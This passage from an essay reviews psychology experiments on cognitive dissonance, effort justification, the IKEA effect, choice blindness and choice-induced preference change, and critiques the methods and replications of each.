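According to the dissonance explanation, which Fazio, Zanna and Cooper later relied on, people don't revise their opinions if they can blame their unease on something else. By the same logic, a student who feels uneasy despite taking a "relaxing" pill decides that the essay must really bother him. Self-perception theory gives no reason for the pill to make a difference.

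*Dissonance Arousal* (Croyle and Cooper, 1983) recounts a later study, from 1978, that used a drug in place of the belief. Students took a sedative, an amphetamine or a placebo, and all were told it was a placebo. Among students given high choice, the amphetamine increased attitude change and the sedative reduced it. The amphetamine even changed the attitudes of students given little choice.

Croyle and Cooper wanted to measure the arousal directly. In their first experiment, 30 Princeton students who opposed a campus alcohol ban wrote essays, ten in each condition. Those who freely argued for the ban moved 7.2 points towards it on a 31-point scale, compared with 2.5 for those with little choice. The second experiment repeated this with electrodes attached to the participants. The free-choice group showed more of the small spontaneous changes in skin conductance that indicate arousal (8.1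 on average, compared with 5.5 with little choice), but they did not change their attitudes. Croyle and Cooper suggested that they had blamed their tension on the equipment. That may be right, but neither experiment observed arousal and attitude change in the same people. The explanation also lets the theory accommodate a result that would otherwise count against it.

### The 39-laboratory replication

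All of these studies were small. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated Croyle and Cooper's first experiment on a scale intended to settle whether choice matters. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them. Outside experts approved the design and planned analyses before data collection began.

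In nearly every laboratory, the essay argued for raising tuition fees. Most students had given their opinion of the policy in a survey at least a week earlier. In the laboratory, they learned from a computer that a university committee wanted arguments, and they had three to five minutes to write three short paragraphs. One group argued for higher fees after being reminded that this was voluntary. A second group argued for higher fees because they were told to. A third group, also reminded that they were free to choose, wrote a neutral essay suggesting other topics for the committee to look into. Including this third group improved on most earlier studies, in which even the comparison group had argued against its own views.

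| Average | Fees essay, high choice | Fees essay, low choice | Neutral essay, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students who heard the reminder felt freer, but it made no difference to their attitudes. The d for high against low choice was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). Earlier meta-analyses of this design had put the effect at 0.51 or 0.81, and Croyle and Cooper's figures imply 2.40. Excluding students who had refused or ignored the instructions, as older studies did, didn't change the result.

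Students who freely argued for the policy supported it more than those who wrote the neutral essay (d = 0.26). Their support had risen by a full point since the survey, but the neutral group's had also risen by about half a point, so arguing for the policy can account for only about half of their shift.

This is a problem for both of the older theories, because Bem's depends on choice as much as dissonance theory does. A version of dissonance theory that requires only inconsistency, not choice, fits better, and the students who wrote the fees essay did report more discomfort and conflict. However, the more uncomfortable or conflicted they felt, the less they supported the policy. If discomfort were producing the gap in support between the fees essay and the neutral one, adjusting for discomfort should have shrunk it, but when Vaidis and colleagues did so, the gap grew slightly. They are cautious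 about this result because they measured feelings after attitudes and had not designed the study to test the link. Students who strongly disliked the policy may also have felt more discomfort and changed their attitudes less.

The remaining possible explanation is self-persuasion. Someone who spends a few minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find one or two of them decent. This requires no choice and no discomfort. Festinger and Carlsmith already knew of experiments by Janis and King in which people who improvised a speech changed their opinions more than people who heard one or read one aloud from a script. Janis and King attributed the difference to the new arguments the speakers had thought up. The replication can't test this explanation because its neutral group neither wrote nor read a case for higher fees. It needed a fourth group that read other students' arguments. The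 version that researchers later ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, has the same problem.

### Objections and the reply

Three commentaries followed, and Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answered them for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who study dissonance, raised the most serious objection. They noted that the low-choice students rated their freedom at 4.44 out of 9, close to the middle of the scale. If these students felt moderately free, both groups may have experienced dissonance and changed their minds because of it.

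A comparison with the original study gives this some support. Croyle and Cooper's high-choice students rated their freedom about two thirds of the way up the scale, much like those in the replication. But their low-choice students rated theirs only about 30% of the way up, compared with 43% in the replication. In a second commentary, Pauer and colleagues suggested that this is because consent forms now stress that participation is voluntary, so it is hard to make any student feel compelled.

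Sleegers and colleagues replied that among 61 earlier studies reporting perceived choice, nine had low-choice groups that felt even freer, and their authors still interpreted the results as supporting the theory. This argument is weaker than it looks because it relies on the kind of small study that the same reply later calls unreliable. Sleegers and colleagues argue more convincingly that the theory did not rule out this design in advance, because dissonance theorists have never agreed on how free a person must feel, or on whether the effect grows gradually with freedom or appears only above some threshold.

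Pauer and colleagues also reanalyzed the data and found that among students who wrote the fees essay, those who felt freer supported the policy more. Sleegers and colleagues pointed out that this is only a correlation, and that students with strong objections may both feel less free and change their views less. Among students who wrote the neutral essay, those who felt freer supported the policy less, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

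Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also proposed that students might have blamed their unease on the pandemic or on a nervous experimenter, that the essays were too long, or that a short filler task beforehand had made the topic seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues answered that five minutes of writing is not long, and that if a brief filler task can abolish dissonance, dissonance must be rare in daily life, because people have nearly always just been doing something else. They also argued that blaming the pandemic should have removed the effect of the essay as well. That follows only if the essay's effect came from discomfort, because the effect would have survived if students were persuading themselves.

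The reply's survey of the older literature is harder to dismiss. Across 104 induced-compliance studies, Sleegers and colleagues found an average of about 17 people per condition and a maximum of 70. Apart from their own study, none was preregistered. A study needs 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a typical effect in social psychology (d = 0.43). With 17, the chance is less than 25%. Because studies this small nearly always reported success, many failures probably went unpublished. The pill experiment belongs to this literature and had 13 or fewer students in each condition, so its neat pattern deserves less confidence than textbooks have given it.

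Sleegers and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not refute dissonance theory, since they tested only one of several procedures. Vaidis and colleagues have released a third of their data and promised the other two thirds within four years of publication, so that others can choose an analysis using the first part and check it on the rest.

### From a five-minute essay to a month's assignment

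The replication is still the best evidence on how arguing an assigned case affects a person's opinion. Students who were simply instructed to argue the case shifted their opinions as much as those who were told it was up to them. If that carries over to offices, the civil servant's views could still drift towards the flood report even though a manager ordered it.

The shift was small, though, and left students well short of endorsing higher fees. After writing in favor of them, the average student still rated them at about 2.6 out of 9. Nobody asked the students how good they thought their essays were or gave them a chance to continue writing, so the result shows a change in their opinions about the policy, but not whether they valued their essays or would have kept working on them.

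The effort was also slight. Five minutes of writing moved people by half a point, but these data don't show that a month would move them a great deal. In a month, the civil servant could think of more arguments for flood defenses, but she could also discover which of them are bad. She also started with no opinion, whereas the students began firmly opposed. An experimenter would have to vary how long people write to find out whether more labor moves them further.

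## Experiments in which people suffer for, build or make something

The essay experiments could not test whether hardship or labor itself makes people value something, because students in every group wrote for the same few minutes. Testing that requires giving some people more hardship or labor than others. Psychologists first did this by making a group unpleasant to join. Half a century later, marketing researchers did it by having people assemble flat-packed boxes and Lego.

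### Unpleasant initiations

A club with a harsh initiation probably has keener members than one that takes anybody, because people who are only mildly interested won't put up with the initiation. Aronson and Mills (1959), in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, avoided this selection effect by assigning initiations at random. They recruited 63 college women for discussions of the psychology of sex and told two thirds of them that they first had to pass an "embarrassment test". In the severe version, women read 12 obscene words and two explicit passages from novels aloud to the experimenter. In the mild version, they read five words such as "virgin" and "petting". The remaining women joined without a test. Each of the three groups had 21 women.

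Each woman then listened through headphones to what she believed was her new group's meeting. They all heard the same recording, in which three students mumbled and contradicted themselves while discussing the sexual behavior of animals. Aronson and Mills made the discussion as dull as they could, because having suffered to join a group should conflict more with finding it dull. The women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales from 0 to 15, for a maximum total of 255.

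The average total was 195.3 after the severe test, 171.1 after the mild one and 166.7 with no test. The difference between the severe and mild groups gives a d of about 0.73. The mild test made almost no difference, and Aronson and Mills suggested that it was too slight to need justifying. (The published figures contain a small error. The two parts of the no-test group's score add up to 170.1, not 166.7, but the severe group is well ahead either way.)

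Reading obscene passages is an awkward choice of hardship, though, because it may have aroused the women or made them more curious about the group. The dull discussion may have come as a relief, or seemed pleasant by contrast. Passing the test may also have put the women in a good mood.

Gerard and Mathewson (1966), in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group*, tested these explanations with electric shocks instead. According to the British Psychological Society's article *The initiation ceremony experiments* (2015), half the participants thought they were joining a discussion club and half thought they were in an ordinary psychology experiment. Some people in each half received strong shocks and others weak ones. The experimenters told the would-be club members that the shocks were part of a test of whether they could stay objective. Everyone then heard a worthless discussion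 of cheating in college.

Strong shocks raised the ratings of the recording only among people who thought they were joining the club. If relief or contrast explained the effect, ratings should have risen just as much among the others, who had felt the same shocks. So pain made the recording sound better only when people saw it as a requirement for joining. Telling people that they had passed lowered their ratings, which is evidence against the good-mood explanation.

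More recently, Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, put 70 participants through a severe or a mild initiation consisting of subtraction problems, and did not find that the severe one made them identify more with the group. BPS objected that this is nothing like a real initiation. That is fair if the aim is to explain fraternities, but hard subtraction is much closer to assigned office work than electric shocks are, and effort justification is supposed to cover ordinary effort too. If the effect appears only after something as unpleasant as a shock, it probably has little to do with a month of office work.

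### Ten weeks in a fraternity

Real initiations last longer and hurt more than the ones in these laboratory experiments, but the groups that hold them rarely let researchers study them. Cimino and Thomas (2022), in *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?*, got access to an anonymous American fraternity and tracked six sets of recruits. Hazing, the harsh part of joining such a group, can include intense exercise, servile chores, heavy drinking and paddling.

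According to Kent State University's *Groundbreaking Study of Fraternity Hazing Co-Authored by Kent State Researcher*, recruits filled in an anonymous survey five times over about ten weeks. They rated how harsh and how much fun the hazing was, and reported their solidarity with the group. The researchers used seven measures of solidarity so that critics could not easily object that they had measured the wrong kind.

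The recruits grew closer to one another and to the chapter, but the harshness of the hazing seemed to contribute little. In The Daily Texan's *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities* (2022), Aldo Cimino described slight positive links between severity and solidarity, which were "dwarfed" by the link between solidarity and fun.

This doesn't refute the laboratory studies. Nobody assigned recruits to harsh or gentle treatment at random, and no group went without hazing. The harshness ratings are also a problem, because Aronson and Mills had pointed out that people can justify an ordeal by deciding that it wasn't so bad. A recruit who did this might report strong solidarity and mild hazing, which would hide the effect the study was meant to detect. The ratings of fun could instead exaggerate the link between fun and solidarity, because recruits who already like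 the group will probably enjoy its events more. And recruits to a fraternity that throws good parties have less to justify than people who join a tedious seminar on animals.

In the laboratory, Aronson and Mills told the women that existing members had joined before the test was introduced, so that they wouldn't feel bonded by a shared ordeal. Fraternity recruits, on the other hand, suffer together, which should strengthen any link between hardship and solidarity, but the link in the fraternity was still small.

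Most likely, suffering for admission can raise liking a little under the right conditions, but ordinary enjoyment matters much more in a real group. Cimino also suggested that hazing may serve to drive out less committed recruits. If so, the devotion of those who remain would be an effect of selection, which is the problem that Aronson and Mills set out to remove.

### Boxes, paper frogs and Lego

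Norton and colleagues had people make something, rather than suffer to join a group that others had made. They measured how much people valued what they made by asking them to bid real money for it.

For the boxes and the origami, each person bid the most they would pay, and the experimenter then drew a price at random. The person bought the item at that price if it was no higher than their bid, and otherwise there was no sale. Because the bid affected whether someone bought the item but not the price, nobody could gain by bidding more or less than the item was worth to them. For the Lego, the members of a pair bid against each other for both sets, and the higher bidder for each set paid their own bid.

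| Product | People | Bid for own item | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage box | 52 | $0.78 | $0.48 from people who received the box ready-built |
| Origami frog or crane | 106, including the strangers | $0.23 | $0.05 from strangers for the same pieces; $0.27 from other strangers for experts' pieces |
| Lego, built | 40 | $0.84 | $0.42 for the partner's set |
| Lego, built and then taken apart | 40 | $0.43 | $0.29 for the partner's set |
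| Lego, received ready-built | 38 | $0.32 | $0.26 for the partner's set |
| Storage box, finished | 39, including the comparison group | $1.46 | $0.59 from people who had to stop two steps early |

The origami folders didn't seem to know that their work looked poor to others. Norton and colleagues had 14 more students fold a crane, bid on it and guess what the average student at their university would bid. The students bid $0.19 on average and guessed that others would bid $0.21, far more than the strangers in the main experiment had bid.

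In the Lego experiment, builders bid twice as much for their own set as for their partner's, but they also bid more for their partner's set than people with ready-built sets did ($0.42 against $0.26). Building may have made Lego in general more appealing. It may also have led people to expect a high bid from their partner, which is a reason to bid more in this kind of auction.

Most of these experiments were small, and several results were only just statistically significant. The first box study had about 26 people in each group, well short of the 86 needed to detect a typical effect reliably. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overstate its size, so the 63% premium that builders paid for their boxes is more likely to be too high than too low. The statistical evidence is stronger for the origami result and for the finding that builders liked their boxes more.

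### Unfinished and dismantled work

The Lego experiment separated effort from its result. People who built a set and then took it apart had put in more work and handled the bricks for longer than people who left theirs built, but they bid about half as much for it. If effort created value by itself, they should have bid at least as much as the others.

This affects what one can conclude from the other experiments. In Aronson and Mills's experiment, everyone in the severe group got into the discussion group, so suffering always came with success. Someone who buys a box to assemble likewise gets, in effect, an hour of successful labor. Unless an experiment removes either the effort or the success, its results would look the same whichever one people valued.

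Still, the people who dismantled their sets were bidding on loose bricks, which are not quite the same object as a finished model, even if they could be reassembled in a few minutes. Their bids also don't show that labor added nothing. They bid $0.14 more for their own set than for their partner's, compared with $0.06 more among people with ready-built sets. Neither difference was statistically reliable, but the groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a modest effect of effort.

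The unfinished box is weaker evidence on this point, although the difference in bids was larger. People who stopped two steps early had done less work than those who finished, so effort and completion varied together. They were also bidding on a box that still needed assembly, but Norton and colleagues note that finishing it would have taken little effort. The experiment shows that builders value a finished box more than a half-built one, but it can't show that half-building adds no value, because it had no group that built nothing.

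This suggests that the civil servant's attachment to her report may depend on how close it is to being finished. If the ministry shelves it at chapter three, her four rewrites may add less to how much she values it than they would have if she had finished it. She might also mind the shelving more, since Norton and colleagues cite evidence that people brood over tasks they fail to complete. Bids measure how much people value a product, not how much they mind that a project has ended.

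### Pride, ownership or knowledge

Mochon, Norton and Ariely (2012), in *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*, tested the competence account in two ways.

In the first experiment, people either built a Lego car or received one ready-built. The researchers dropped four participants, leaving 75. Builders bid $1.20 for the car and non-builders $0.57. Everyone then rated how proud they were of the car and how much they planned to show it off, and the researchers averaged the two answers to measure competence. Builders scored 4.39 out of 7 and non-builders 2.81. When the researchers adjusted for this score, the estimated effect of building on bids fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. Builders were also in a better mood, but mood didn't explain their bids.

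That is less persuasive than it sounds, because people rated how proud they were of the product they had created, and the non-builders had created nothing. The score therefore partly reflects who built the car. People also bid before rating their pride, and someone who had just offered $2 for a toy car might well report being proud of it.

The second experiment is better because the researchers changed the need to feel competent instead of only measuring it. Before seeing the storage box, some people wrote about the value that mattered most to them, and others wrote about one they had ranked ninth of eleven. Writing about their most important value should leave people with less need to prove their worth by building the box. Builders bid more than non-builders among those who wrote about the ninth value ($0.72 against $0.46), but not among those who wrote about their most important value ($0.49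 against $0.58). With 119 people in four groups, both the difference in the ninth-value group and the interaction were right at the threshold of significance.

If the result is real, it favors an explanation based on self-image, but not specifically on competence. Affirming a value also usually reduces attitude change in dissonance experiments, and it could stop a builder from feeling foolish for having spent time on a plain black box. So results from the writing exercise can't distinguish builders who are proud from builders who are justifying wasted effort. The experiment with dismantled Lego distinguishes them better.

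Two further experiments tried to lower people's confidence with hard math problems. In the first, with 75 people, 58% of those given four very hard problems said they would rather assemble a bookcase themselves than have it arrive assembled, compared with 33% of those given four easy ones. In the second, with 41 people, 74% chose a table that needed assembly after one hard problem, compared with 27% after an easy one. These results fit the competence account, but the choices were hypothetical and made before any assembly, so they are not evidence about how people value something they have already made.

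Ownership remains a serious alternative explanation. Norton and colleagues argue against it because the people who dismantled their Lego had held it longer, and touching a thing for longer usually makes it feel more like one's own. But a feeling of ownership could also come from making the thing, and dismantling it could end that feeling. Legal ownership can't explain the box results, since both builders and non-builders had to buy the box to keep it.

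The results are harder to explain by a builder's extra knowledge. A builder learns how well the panels fit, and might pay more because she is sure the box won't collapse. But the people who dismantled their Lego knew their sets as well as anyone, and that didn't keep their bids up. If the 14 crane folders had valued their cranes for something only the maker could know, they should have expected other students to bid less than they themselves had, but they expected about the same bid.

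Unlike a paper crane, though, a long report may have many hidden merits, so the civil servant's higher opinion of hers could be partly accurate. The objects in these experiments sold for pennies, and Norton and colleagues say they don't know how the effect changes with more expensive ones. They also suggest that people may grow less attached to a product when many others contributed to it, as is often the case with a government report.

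### Avoiding effort and valuing it afterwards

People mostly don't seek out the work of making things, even if that work raises the value they place on the result. When Mochon and colleagues asked 51 people whether they would generally pay more for products that came assembled or for products they had to assemble, 92% said assembled, although the builders in the same series of studies had paid more for what they had built.

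People generally avoid effort and choose the easier of two routes to the same reward. But effort can also make people value the reward more, and they sometimes choose an activity because it is hard, as mountaineers do. The psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola named this the effort paradox in 2018. Norton and colleagues note that rats and starlings have also preferred food that took effort to get.

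The two halves are consistent if they concern different times. People expect the work to be a nuisance before they start, but once it is over they have the thing they made, and perhaps the knowledge that they could make it. The hard-math experiments also fit this explanation, because people whose confidence had suffered were more willing beforehand to take on the work. Timing can't explain everything, though, since people choose to climb mountains knowing that it will be exhausting.

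Mochon and colleagues suggest that managers may keep funding failing projects partly because the IKEA effect leads them to believe their own ideas are better. This is plausible, but none of these experiments asked anyone to keep working, so they don't show that overvaluing a product makes people more committed to it.

### Creative work with and without AI help

AI tools let people make things with much less effort. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked 651 people in three studies to recall and rate one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. Most of the works were writing or visual art.

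The researchers measured how much love people thought their work contained, using statements such as "It contains love". This follows earlier research that defined such love as a warm passion for a product or for making it. It isn't the same as what one would pay for the product, which they asked about separately. The second study, with 250 people in Britain, included both, on scales from 1 to 7:

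| Rating by the creator | Made alone | Made with AI | After adjusting for effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love in the work | 5.60 | 3.92 | Gap remains |
| Effort | 5.39 | 3.86 | |
| Quality | 5.38 | 4.92 | Gap disappears |
| Expensiveness (how valuable it would be if sold) | 3.19 | 2.83 | Gap reverses |

People felt that the work they had made alone contained more love and expressed them more authentically. These differences remained when Carson and colleagues adjusted for how much effort people said each work took, and the researchers conclude that this rules out effort justification.

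That holds at most for some of the ratings. The ratings of quality and expensiveness come closest to measuring how people valued the product, and effort accounted for the gaps in both. Once the researchers held effort constant, people thought that their AI-assisted works were about as good as their own and would be more valuable if sold. This suggests that people judged the AI-assisted work worse roughly to the extent that it had taken less effort, as one would expect if they valued effort. The ratings of love and authenticity seem to depend on something else as well, perhaps on whether people felt that the work came from them.

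Even for love, adjusting for effort does not guarantee that the works compared took equal effort, because effort was measured with three survey questions about what people remembered, and any difference those questions missed stays in the comparison. People may also have used AI for projects they already cared less about. In the British study, 59 of the works made alone were crafts, hobby projects or do-it-yourself jobs, compared with 25 of those made with AI, and people probably love something like a hand-knitted scarf more to begin with.

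The third study tried to change how much people loved their creative work. Some of the 200 participants read about the passion that goes into creative work and described what they had felt passionate about in their own. Others read that creating can be routine and described the parts they had felt little passion for. The two groups' ratings of love hardly differed (5.97 and 5.64). Carson and colleagues suggest that love for a finished work may be hard to change, but a short passage of text may be a weak way to change how someone feels about something they made long ago.

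The researchers chose not to assign people to work with or without AI because they doubted that a laboratory task could produce feelings this personal. But people grew attached to the paper frogs within minutes, which suggests that a laboratory task can produce such feelings, at least about value. To test whether AI help matters apart from the effort it saves, an experiment could assign everyone the same task, give half of them AI help and match the hours the two groups spend.

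## Amnesia, false records, children and animals

The civil servant remembers her month of work, knows that she did it, and can think of reasons it was worthwhile. The rival theories disagree about how much of this a person needs before their attitude changes. To find out, researchers have studied subjects who lack part of it: patients who soon forget what they did, people whom an experimenter misleads about what they did, and young children and animals, who probably have little self-image to defend. Most of these experiments involve choosing something rather than working on it, so they are better evidence about the mechanism than about labor.

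### Patients who forget what they chose

The usual procedure comes from a 1956 experiment by the psychologist Jack Brehm. Women rated eight appliances, chose which of two similarly rated ones to take home, and rated all eight again. They rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call the combined size of these two changes the "spread". For decades they took it as evidence of choice-supportive bias, the tendency to like an option more because one has chosen it.

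Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, gave a version of this test to 12 patients with anterograde amnesia, who quickly forget new information once distracted, and to 12 other people of similar age. Each person ranked 15 small art prints, then chose which of two pairs they would rather hang at home. One pair contained the prints they had ranked 4th and 10th, and the other contained their 6th and 12th. They then briefly named foreign cities and ranked the prints again.

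The average spread was 2.33 places among the patients and 1.98 in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group was good at picking out the four critical prints afterwards. For the prints they picked out, the comparison group correctly said whether they had chosen or rejected them 91% of the time, while the patients were right 44% of the time, about what they would get by guessing. In a second experiment, 32 Harvard students took the same test, and half of them had to count low-pitched tones while choosing and re-ranking. The students who counted tones later recognized far fewer of the prints (35%, against 67%), but their spread was almost the same (1.35, against 1.32).

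Lieberman and colleagues concluded that attitudes can change more or less automatically, without memory of the act. They acknowledged that the patients might have changed their minds while choosing, when they still knew what they were doing. That could fit dissonance theory, which requires the memory only while the conflict lasts. It would be harder to explain with self-perception theory if people infer their attitudes only when asked.

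### How a fixed preference can seem to change

The procedure has a more basic problem, which went largely unnoticed for half a century. In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that a choice also reveals what a person liked beforehand. Ratings are imprecise, so someone who gives two prints the same rating probably still likes one slightly more. They will tend to choose that print, and to rate it higher than the other the next time.

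Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people each rate two prints at 7 out of 10. Half of them really like the first print at 8 and the second at 6, and the other half are the reverse. Every first rating happened to be a point off, and nobody's preferences ever change. If everyone chooses the print they really prefer, the chosen prints will average 8 in the second round of ratings and the rejected ones 6:

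spread = (8 − 7) + (7 − 6) = 2

If people pick their real favorite only three times in four, the averages are 7.5 and 6.5, a spread of 1. The spread falls to zero only if their choices are unrelated to their preferences.

Chen and Risen tested this on 80 people, who ranked 15 prints twice and chose between the two they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half chose before the second ranking, as usual, and had a spread of 2.20. The other half chose after both rankings and had a spread of 1.75, even though they had not yet made a choice to rationalize when they ranked the prints. In a second experiment, 100 people chose a poster they knew they would receive. The spread was 1.94 for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). At face value, about half of the usual effect in that experiment was a real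 change and half was an artifact.

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that the procedure produces a spread when preferences are stable. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is wrong as stated but holds in a particular case. The experiments still establish the practical problem, because people had a spread before they chose.

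Later researchers avoided the flaw by adding a group that chose last or by ensuring that the choice couldn't reflect a preference. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, pooled four such studies and found a d of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of the traditional design. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies of 2,191 people and estimated the effect at 0.40, with no sign that unpublished failures explained it. So choosing something probably makes people like it somewhat more.

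*Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2023) reports a large preregistered experiment with real money that found no evidence that choosing an option increases later preference for it. People first chose between a target lottery and another that was obviously better or obviously worse, which let the researchers decide at random who would take the target and who would reject it, without deceiving anyone. Both groups later chose the target over a third lottery about equally often. But an obvious choice causes no conflict and reveals little about the chooser beyond a liking for money, so neither dissonance theory nor self-perception theory gives much reason to expect a change. The result is mainly evidence against the idea that any act of choosing is enough to change preferences.

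### The amnesia test repeated

The amnesic patients' spread doesn't show that their preferences changed, because the artifact could also explain it. Izuma and Murayama note that people who rank twice before choosing still show a spread, even though they have no choice to remember yet.

Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, repeated the test with the missing control. Their 12 patients had a milder amnesia, caused by degeneration of the hippocampus, which is involved in recalling events. Patients and healthy people rated holiday destinations twice, making some choices between the ratings and, as a control, others afterwards. In both groups, the spread was larger for remembered choices made between the ratings than for those made afterwards, as expected if choosing changes preferences. For forgotten choices, the order made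 no difference in either group.

The patients were right about both destinations in a pair 26.8% of the time, and guessing would give 25%, so many of the "remembered" choices must have been lucky guesses. Chammat and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stricter standard that also considered whether people felt they remembered, and found the same pattern.

This is better evidence than the 2001 study's, but it doesn't prove that memory causes the change. Nobody assigned people to remember some choices and forget others, and thinking hard about a choice may make people both remember it and revise their opinions of the options. Someone who has forgotten a choice may also guess that they picked whatever they like now, so if their preference has changed to match the choice, they will seem to remember it. Counting a choice as remembered only when people were right about both destinations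 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. There is no good evidence that an attitude changes after a choice the person can't recall, though the 2017 study is too small to rule it out.

### Defending a choice one did not make

If memory matters, a false memory might have the same effect as a true one. Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, two of the critics of Cushman's account of rationalization, tested this with a card trick. In their 2005 paper with colleagues, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it.

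People noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time, and at most 26% even when the researchers counted suspicions voiced after the experiment. They did no better when the two faces looked quite different. Independent raters found the explanations for switched faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some people cited features that only the new face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others described the original face, for instance by praising a smile when the woman in the photo they were holding looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues called the failure to notice "choice blindness".

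Forgetting alone doesn't explain why people fail to notice that their choice has been switched. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* found that people could recall their original choice fairly accurately and still miss the switch.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested whether the switch also changed what people liked by having 40 people choose from the same pairs a second time. When the experimenter had handed over the right photograph, people chose the same face again 93% of the time. After a switch, this fell to 57%. If they hadn't noticed the switch, it fell to 44%, so they now chose the face they had turned down more often than the one they had picked. Their ratings moved in the same direction, even when they rated each face by itself at the end.

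Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply to this result, because the experimenter decided at random which choices to switch. Looking at the rejected face for longer doesn't explain it either. In a second experiment, people who spent ten seconds looking at a face they knew they had rejected still picked their original favorite 78% of the time, compared with 62% after a switch.

The switch gave people a false belief, but they also had to defend the face aloud. They may have talked themselves into liking it, much as students who write an essay may persuade themselves, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The supposedly subliminal choice between vacation destinations, which Cushman cited, comes closer to separating them. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, people thought the names of destinations had flashed past, but they had been shown only meaningless symbols. They still came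 to like the destination they had "chosen", though not if a computer had made the pick. So a record of a choice may be enough to change what people like, even without a real preference behind it or any speech in its defense. The effect was small, and Izuma and Murayama point out that it was significant only on the more lenient, one-tailed test.

Johansson and colleagues think self-perception explains their result better than dissonance does. In a separate study, people's pupils widened, a sign of surprise or strain, when they noticed a switch but not when they missed one. This is some evidence against discomfort as the cause, although pupils are an indirect measure of it.

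Johansson and colleagues report that in a 2012 study of moral opinions on current political controversies, people detected only about half of the changes made to their answers. In another study, false records of people's answers strongly influenced their voting intentions a week before a national election. These results suggest that the effect isn't limited to preferences that matter little to most people, such as those between faces, but a survey answer still takes only moments to give.

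These people are the closest human counterpart to an agent that reads another agent's record as its own. But nobody in these studies received a false record of a month's work, and the civil servant would surely notice a forged account of her own month's work. She might not notice if someone reversed one minor recommendation in chapter two, and the experiments suggest that she could then defend it.

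### Children and monkeys

In Aronson's version of dissonance theory, dissonance depends on seeing oneself as sensible or decent. Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007), in *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance*, looked for the effect of choosing in four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys, whose self-images are presumably simpler. They found three stickers that a child liked equally, or three colors of M&M's that a monkey was equally quick to fetch. The subject chose between two of them, and then between the rejected one and the third. In the comparison condition, the experimenter decided which of the first two the subject got.

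| Subjects | Took the third item after choosing | Took the third item after no choice |
|---|---|---|
| 30 children, stickers (2007) | 63.0% | 47.2% |
| 6 capuchins, M&M's (2007) | 60.0% | 38.3% |
| 96 children, hidden toys (2010) | 66.7% | 35.4% |
| 7 capuchins, Skittles (2010) | 60% | 49% |

Chen and Risen showed that stable preferences also predict the 2007 results, which look like a fall in liking for the rejected item. A child may have slight preferences among items A, B and C that the first test missed. If she picks A over B, her order is probably ABC, ACB or CAB. C comes ahead of B in two of these three orders, so she should choose C over B about 67% of the time without changing her mind. The children and the monkeys both chose C slightly less often than that.

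Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010), in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*, answered by making the first choice uninformative. Children reached into a stocking and picked one of two toys without seeing its color. Monkeys searched a box that seemed to hold two candies but held only the one the experimenter had left there. Both groups again tended to prefer the third item afterwards.

Hiding the options solves the problem with the first choice but creates one with the second. Izuma and Murayama object that the children's final choice can't measure which toy they liked, because those toys were also hidden in stockings. The monkeys made ten further choices in a row, any of which might have changed their preferences. Part of the children's result also came from the comparison condition, where most of them chose the stocking with the toy they hadn't been given, perhaps only because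 the experimenter had withheld it.

An older experiment that Egan and colleagues describe avoids these difficulties. Aronson and Carlsmith found in 1963 that four-year-olds who obeyed a mild warning to leave an attractive toy alone later liked it less than children who obeyed a severe one. A severe warning is reason enough not to play with a toy, but a mild one doesn't fully explain why a child obeyed. More recently, *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reported that choices shaped preferences in experiments with 189 infants who could not yet talk. If that result holds up, the effect does not require an elaborate view of oneself and can hardly depend on putting a justification into words.

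### Pigeons that work for food

Animal researchers have studied effort more directly. In a 2000 experiment by Clement, Feltus, Kaiser and Zentall, pigeons preferred signals that had followed more work to signals that had followed less. Egan and colleagues describe a later study by Friedrich and Zentall in which pigeons preferred to eat from a feeder they associated with greater effort.

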